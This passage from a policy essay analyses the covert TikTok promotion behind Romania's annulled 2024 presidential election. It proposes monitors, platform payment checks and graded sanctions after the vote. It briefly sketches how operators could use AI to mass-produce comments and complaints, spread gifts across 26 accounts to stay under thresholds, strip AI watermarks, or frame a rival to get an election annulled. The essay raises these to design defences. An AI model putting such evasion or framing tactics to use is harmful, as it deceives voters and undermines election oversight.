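A label still depends on someone being willing to declare the payment. The repository may help against hidden advertising mostly through its missing entries. If thirty influencers post the same message in a week and the repository has no entry for it, a journalist or a rival has something concrete to report. This works less well against accounts run by AI, because the operator pays nobody to publish and there is no influencer who could produce a contract.

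Campaigners also have reason to complain about the regulation, because Google and Meta stopped accepting political advertisements in the EU in October 2025 rather than comply with it. Newcomers have therefore lost a cheap, legal way to become known, but dishonest ones can still pay influencers in secret. EPDE made a similar argument about TikTok's older ban.

Spending checks could have exposed problems with Georgescu's campaign sooner. Romanian candidates must run their campaigns through one bank account and report each payment to the Permanent Electoral Authority within three days, according to ODIHR, so the authority could have noticed that Georgescu was reporting nothing. But it has no clear power to look beyond the documents that candidates submit, its staff check them by hand, and the largest fine it can impose is about €10,000. Peșchir's payments in the indictment total more than 25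 times that. The rules also apply only during the official campaign, which began on 25 October 2024, but prosecutors date Peșchir's first gift to 13 October.

A better check would start from what the public can see. If a candidate declares no campaign spending while hundreds of unlabelled videos promote him, the election authority should ask him in writing who made them, and publish the question and the answer. Georgescu would have had to name his organisers or deny knowing them. Prosecutors could later have compared a denial with the messages they found between his account and Peșchir.

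A declaration of zero spending can be true, though. The Venice Commission notes that success online does not show that a candidate broke the spending rules, and that it is hard to decide which supporters' posts count as part of the campaign. AI makes campaign accounts even less informative. If a model can write two million comments for under a thousand dollars, there may be no missing hundreds of thousands for an auditor to find.

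Platforms could check payments themselves. Peșchir's gifts averaged about $5,500 a day. If TikTok had to identify anyone who gave more than $10,000 in gifts around an election, he would have crossed that threshold on about the second day, almost six weeks before the vote. TikTok could then have looked at which streamers he was paying and what they were saying. He could have stayed under the threshold by spreading the money over 26 accounts, which AI agents could run for him. The check would therefore have to follow bank cards and digital wallets as well as usernames, since AI agents could not supply 26 unconnected sources of money.

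Checking every user's identity would be more powerful but much harder to justify. The seller in Turkey would have needed 27,217 people willing to lend their names, but nine million Romanians would also have had to prove who they were to a company many of them distrust. Some people have good reasons to post anonymously, such as a civil servant who criticises a minister. A narrower rule could cover only accounts that pay, receive payment or reach very large audiences. The case for some such rule grows as AI accounts become harder to recognise by their behaviour, because a verified link to a real person is difficult to fake.

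The DSA's risk assessments are supposed to find these weaknesses in advance. Large platforms must carry one out at least once a year, and before they launch a feature likely to have a critical effect, as the newspaper Curierul Național explains. In March 2024 the Commission added election guidelines, which recommend that platforms set up a dedicated team for each election, work with national authorities, prepare for incidents and review their performance afterwards. The guidelines are not binding, but a platform that ignores them may have to show that its own measures work as well.

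These guidelines were eight months old when Romanians voted, so publishing them was not enough. A regulator could require a practical test instead. Recorder's experiment with an invented politician exposed a weakness that a written assessment could easily miss. Platforms could let outside testers run similar experiments in every country three months before a national vote. Companies would object that the results teach attackers what works, so publication should wait until they have fixed the fault. Testers could also use AI agents to try far more variations than a human team could.

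AI labels would have made little difference in 2024, because Georgescu's clips showed the real man and the emoji comments needed no AI. Labels would have been more relevant to the Facebook pages and TikTok clips of 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required anyone who publishes a deepfake (realistic AI-generated or altered images, audio or video of people or events) to say so. AI companies must also build machine-readable marks into what their systems generate, with a transition period for systems already on the market. But an operator who invents thousands of people will not label their comments, and one who runs a model on private computers can remove the marks. Voters might also start to assume that unlabelled content is real.

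### The warning signs of autumn 2024

Romania's authorities did not lack warning signs before the vote, but different people held them.

| Date in 2024 | Sign | Who could see it at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 June | The Propagator channel opens on Telegram | Anyone who joined |
| 13 October | Peșchir's first gift, according to the indictment | TikTok, the streamer and the viewers |
| From 25 October | Georgescu reports no spending | The Permanent Electoral Authority |
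| 11 November | Long-inactive accounts become active, according to the SRI | TikTok |
| 13 November | Views of the campaign's hashtags start to climb steeply | Anyone tracking trends on TikTok |
| 15 to 21 November | Georgescu passes 6% and then 10% in the polls | Pollsters and their clients |
| 20 November | The Central Electoral Bureau orders the removal of his unlabelled videos | The authorities, TikTok and the public |

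The earliest sign was also the easiest to find, because anyone could join the channel that DFRLab's *Rise of unknown Romanian presidential candidate* (2024) describes as a command hub. The hashtags' rise was public too. By 26 November they ranked ninth worldwide among trending content, according to the interior ministry's note reported by Agerpres (2024).

Most of the delay in blocking the posts came before the removal order, which the Bureau gave after 26 days of official campaigning. The request reached TikTok at 8 a.m. on 21 November, and the company confirmed almost 30 hours later, at 1.47 p.m. the next day, that it had blocked the posts in Romania, according to the second note from the SRI (2024). TikTok says that it acted within 24 hours, according to ITMania. The difference may come from a question that TikTok sent back about the campaign code. When the electoral authority looked for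 the code, it did not find it in any of Georgescu's posts, and anyone could have made the same check from the first day of the campaign.

The response to the campaign began within days of the first round on 24 November. On 26 November the national broadcasting regulator asked the European Commission to investigate TikTok (Ernst, 2024, *Romania urges European Commission to take steps against TikTok*), and the next day three Romanian authorities met the company. TikTok stopped the network of 78 accounts promoting Georgescu on 29 November, according to Dragu. Romanian media and influential Facebook pages mentioned TikTok only 60 times on the day before the vote, but over 800 times on 27 November, according to Informat.ro's *Snapshot. Viral sau ilegal?*. Most of what the public first learned about the campaign came from three to five days of attention, so the same work could have been done before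 the vote if somebody had been responsible for it.

By 15 November, nine days before the vote, an independent monitor could have reported that a Telegram channel was distributing Georgescu's clips with instructions for avoiding TikTok's copy detection, that none of his posts carried the legally required code, and that he had declared no spending. With TikTok's help, it could also have reported that one donor was sending large gifts to streamers who praised him. It could not have reported that Russia was responsible or that 25,000 accounts were involved, but it would not have needed those findings to issue a useful warning.

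These signs are clearer now than they were at the time. The interior ministry's analysis found no artificial amplification on TikTok before the first round. Some signs would have led monitors to suspect the wrong people. For example, TikTok removed more than 150 accounts impersonating Georgescu, but another 650 impersonating other candidates. Voters would soon have stopped listening to a monitor that raised the alarm over every such sign.

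### Who should watch and warn

Since 2019, Canada has had a standing panel of five senior civil servants, including the heads of the justice, public safety and foreign ministries. During a campaign, the panel decides whether an incident threatens a free and fair election. If one does, the panel tells the party leaders and then the public. It made no announcement in the 2019 or 2021 elections, although a public inquiry later found that foreign states had tried to interfere in both. In 2025 the government's election task force held regular public briefings instead of speaking only in an emergency. Three weeks before the vote, it disclosed an operation on the Chinese app WeChat that concerned the prime minister, Mark Carney, and the election went ahead.

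Regular briefings would have suited Romania better than an emergency alert. When Georgescu was polling at about 5%, a special announcement on the evening news would have introduced him to millions of people and let him play the victim, as the removal order later did. A weekly bulletin covering every candidate would have drawn less attention to any one of them. It would also have presented the unlabelled videos as a breach of the rules that viewers could check for themselves.

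A panel of civil servants like Canada's would not work in Romania. Prime Minister Ciolacu was a candidate in November 2024, so a warning about Georgescu from his civil servants would have looked like a campaign tactic. A Romanian panel would need members no government could dismiss, perhaps a retired judge, an election official, a statistician and someone from a group such as Expert Forum. Parties outside parliament should also have a say in choosing them.

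France gives the technical work to VIGINUM, an agency set up in 2021 within the prime minister's national security secretariat. Its staff look for coordinated and inauthentic promotion, but only when they suspect foreign involvement. This restriction keeps the agency from monitoring domestic politics, but it would have been a handicap in Romania, where the best-documented payments came from a programmer in Brașov and some of the videos came from a campaign for the National Liberals. The vote would have been over before VIGINUM could establish whether a foreign state was involved.

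For the re-run, Romania relied more on removing posts than on informing voters. The Bureau ruled on complaints, but ODIHR found that responsibility for the online campaign was spread over several institutions that often worked in parallel. The interior ministry reported about 5,250 posts to the platforms, the communications regulator about 1,150 posts and accounts, and the broadcasting regulator more than 100. Civil society groups reported about 5,500 more. By the second election day, TikTok had removed about 27% of the content the authorities reported, and Meta 60%. A low figure may mean that the platform was slow or that many of the reports were poor. Outsiders could not tell which, because the platforms did not formally explain how they had handled the reports. Much of the removed material came back in edited form.

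ODIHR recommends a permanent body to coordinate this work. It should also exchange data with platforms. In 2024 the SRI had its list of 25,000 accounts and TikTok had device and login records, yet TikTok said on 7 December that nobody had given it any evidence. The body could send a platform a list of suspicious accounts and require answers within 48 hours to a few fixed questions: how many of the accounts share devices, how many are new, and how many people they reached. It would publish totals without naming users. The platform would not have to disclose its algorithm, and the intelligence services would not have to reveal how they compiled the list.

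Stronger AI leaves less time to respond. A network that can change its wording and timing within minutes can adapt before a weekly committee meets, so the monitor would need its own automated tools and staff on duty at night. It would also have to handle false reports. In 2025, election observers suspected that some people had coordinated their complaints to jam the Bureau's agenda, according to Stiripesurse.ro's *Vot Corect Coalition*. An AI model can write thousands of plausible complaints in an hour. Grouping similar complaints and answering them together would help more than hiring additional clerks.

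Officials can disclose quickly once they have decided to. On 7, 12 and 16 May, during the re-run, the Permanent Electoral Authority publicly rebutted false claims about the voting. The last rebuttal came two days before the run-off.

### Graded responses after the vote

Some campaigns will still succeed before anyone notices. Romania had few responses between a small fine and cancelling the whole election. The scheme below is one way to give judges options in between. It follows the Venice Commission in letting the highest electoral body decide first on annulment and a court make the final decision. Its deadlines are suggestions. The Commission considers three to five days right for ordinary election complaints, but accepts that disputes about campaigning and money may take longer.

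| Response | Evidence required | Who decides | Candidate's right to reply | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public notice | Checkable facts, with a stated level of confidence | Independent monitor | 24 hours to comment; the monitor publishes the reply with the notice | 3 days after the finding |
| Removing posts or accounts | A breach in each post, or platform records showing that the account is fake | Electoral bureau or platform; a court on appeal | Immediate reasons and a quick appeal, also for the account's owner | Appeal decided in 2 days |
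| Fine | Records of undeclared money that the campaign knew about | Electoral authority; a court on appeal | 7 days for a written answer | 90 days after the vote |
| Pausing the next round | Documented serious breaches that may have changed who qualified | Constitutional Court, at the request of a candidate or the electoral bureau | 48 hours for a written answer | Ends after 30 days |
| Annulling a round | Proven breaches, published evidence and specific reasons to doubt the result | Electoral bureau, with review by the Constitutional Court | Written evidence and a public hearing | Before the pause ends |
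| Barring a candidate | Proof of personal guilt | Criminal court | Full trial with an appeal | Before registration for a later election |

The fine should depend on the value of the hidden promotion. Romania also refunds the campaign costs of candidates who win at least 3% of the vote, and the electoral authority can withhold the refund. That penalty would not affect a candidate who declared no costs and so has no refund to lose.

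Romania lacked a procedure for pausing an election. A pause would stop a candidate from taking office on the strength of a disputed first round, without committing anyone to cancelling that round. A law should also settle who remains president during the pause.

Other countries have written rules for electoral emergencies in advance. Norway changed its constitution in 2022 so that two-thirds of parliament can order a new election if something extraordinary has kept a significant part of the electorate from voting. The Venice Commission notes that such events can include cyber-attacks and disinformation campaigns. Norway's rule would not have covered Romania, where everyone who wanted to vote could. Malta's constitution allows annulment for foreign influence that may reasonably have affected the result, but that would not cover a wealthy Romanian acting alone. A rule based on undeclared money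 and fake accounts would apply regardless of who was behind them.

### The Romanian case under this scheme

Voters would have read about the Telegram channel, the missing codes and Georgescu's declaration of zero campaign spending in mid-November. TikTok would have blocked the unlabelled videos earlier, because the Bureau would not have waited until four days before the vote to act. Georgescu might still have reached the run-off, but more of his voters would have known how others were promoting him.

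If Georgescu had come first anyway, the authorities would have been justified in pausing the election on 5 December, before Romanians abroad started voting in the run-off. By 28 November they had TikTok's first account figures, and within another week they had the sums Peșchir had paid. The missing codes were a documented breach, and the payments were a serious one. Only 2,740 votes separated second place from third, so the promotion may well have changed who qualified. During the pause, Georgescu would have had 48 hours to answer, and Lasconi and Ciolacu could also have commented.

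The pause would have lasted until 4 January, giving the judges time to learn about the National Liberals' influencer campaign and the network run from Turkey. They could also have asked how many times fake accounts had helped put Georgescu's clips into TikTok's For You feed before the vote.

Under this scheme, judges could reasonably have annulled the first round, because the money was undeclared, the advertising was unlabelled and the race for second place was very close. They could also reasonably have let the run-off go ahead, because nobody had shown that Georgescu owed his place in it to the hidden campaign. Either way, they would have decided after a hearing, with published evidence.

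Under this scheme, Georgescu could have stood in any repeat of the vote, because nobody had proved in court that he directed or paid for the hidden campaign. Stefan Hofmann, who heads the Romanian office of Germany's Konrad Adenauer Foundation, told the Green European Journal that the authorities could instead have disqualified Georgescu and let the second round proceed. This would have preserved the votes cast for the other candidates, but it would have punished him on the weakest part of the evidence. Letting him run again carries a risk for those who wanted him stopped, because he might win. He was the favourite when the Bureau excluded him.

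### Mistakes and misuse

Every measure that removes accounts will remove some real people's accounts. Software that wrongly flagged only 1% of Romania's nine million TikTok users would flag 90,000 of them, more than three times the number of accounts in the network run from Turkey. Luceri and colleagues point out that grassroots movements coordinate too, and Georgescu's volunteers did so openly on Telegram. AI will make this worse because fake accounts will look more like real supporters, so any rule broad enough to catch them will also catch more supporters.

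This problem arose in the re-run even without much use of AI. ODIHR found that the Bureau flagged accounts as inauthentic without clear criteria, and that neither the law nor the regulations provided any. Ordinary people lost their own posts. Removing content should therefore require proof about each post or account, and platforms should restore mistaken removals before the vote, because restoring them afterwards does not help people who were silenced during the campaign. In uncertain cases, a platform could leave a comment visible but stop counting it towards a video's popularity. That would remove most of the benefit of bought comments and have little effect on genuine supporters.

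Governments could also use these powers against opponents. In a November 2026 report, AUR accused the Court, the secret services and the European Commission of doing so (Rachieru, 2026, *Ce cuprinde raportul AUR despre anularea alegerilor prezidențiale din 2024*). Others share this concern. The US State Department's human rights report recorded criticism of the annulment as political interference and an excessive restriction of political speech, according to Romania Insider's *US Department of State criticizes Romania over cancelled presidential elections* (2025).

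AUR's theory of a plot is hard to prove, but its complaint about who held the power is reasonable. Romanians learned from journalists, not from the intelligence services, that a governing party had apparently paid for the ideal-president videos. People would trust a monitor only if it published such findings about the parties in power as readily as about outsiders. The law could require it to apply the same checks to every candidate and publish the results together, so that a government could not order an investigation of a single rival. A determined government could still fill the panel with its friends, so the monitor should only be able to publish, and should have to ask others to remove content, impose fines or annul a vote.

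### When someone wants the election annulled

If hidden promotion is enough to cancel an election, anyone who expects to lose has a reason to secretly promote the likely winner. Nobody has shown that this happened in Romania, but the evidence the judges relied on would be easy to reproduce. An attacker could buy fake followers and comments for a rival and pay a few streamers to praise her without labelling the praise as paid. The rival would truthfully declare no spending on any of this, and her declaration would look like Georgescu's. Ruling 32 treated a declaration of zero spending alongside heavy exposure as evidence against the candidate, and the same evidence would exist against an innocent rival.

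With language models, an attacker would pay almost nothing for comments. The attacker could even make the accounts clumsy on purpose so that investigators would find them in time. According to ODIHR, two candidates in the re-run reported in April 2025 that coordinated inauthentic accounts had targeted them.

If courts can annul an election whenever a breach may have changed the result, a close race has little protection against annulment. In Romania in 2024, an attacker would have needed to influence only about 0.03% of the votes cast to change who came second. Allowing annulment whenever interference occurred would be even worse. In Croatia's presidential election that winter, researchers found Russian-linked bots supporting Zoran Milanović, who won with about three-quarters of the vote. Under that rule, his win could have been annulled despite its margin. The Venice Commission has warned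 that annulment over minor misconduct that did not affect the outcome "could make the electoral process more vulnerable".

Courts therefore have to weigh the size of the breach as well as the margin when deciding whether to annul an election. Judges could ask the platform how many voters saw the hidden promotion before the vote, and how much of that exposure would not have happened without the fake accounts. A few thousand comments that nobody read would not then justify annulment, however narrow the result. Candidates should also be able to report suspicious support for their own campaigns. If a candidate tells the monitor in October that strangers are buying comments for her, those comments will be much harder to use against her in December.

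Letting the same candidates run in a repeat vote reduces the reward for staging interference to get a rival's victory annulled. If the rival can run again, the attacker gains only a delay and a second chance. Romania cited the annulment when it barred Georgescu from the repeat vote. This showed that an annulment could also remove the rival, which makes staging interference far more attractive.

If the bar for annulling an election is high, a campaign with real hidden money may win, and voters may learn the details only after the new president has taken office. Romania has some protection against this, because parliament can suspend a president for serious breaches of the constitution and put removal to a referendum. But the president would command the armed forces and chair the defence council in the meantime. Whoever sets the bar has to weigh that danger against the danger that any hostile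 state or desperate party could get an election cancelled by buying some fake accounts.

Some attackers would want an election annulled because a cancelled election discredits a democracy whoever wins the repeat. Early disclosure is the best defence against them. If voters have been reading about the fake accounts for weeks and still choose the candidate those accounts promoted, judges have much less reason to think the voters were deceived.
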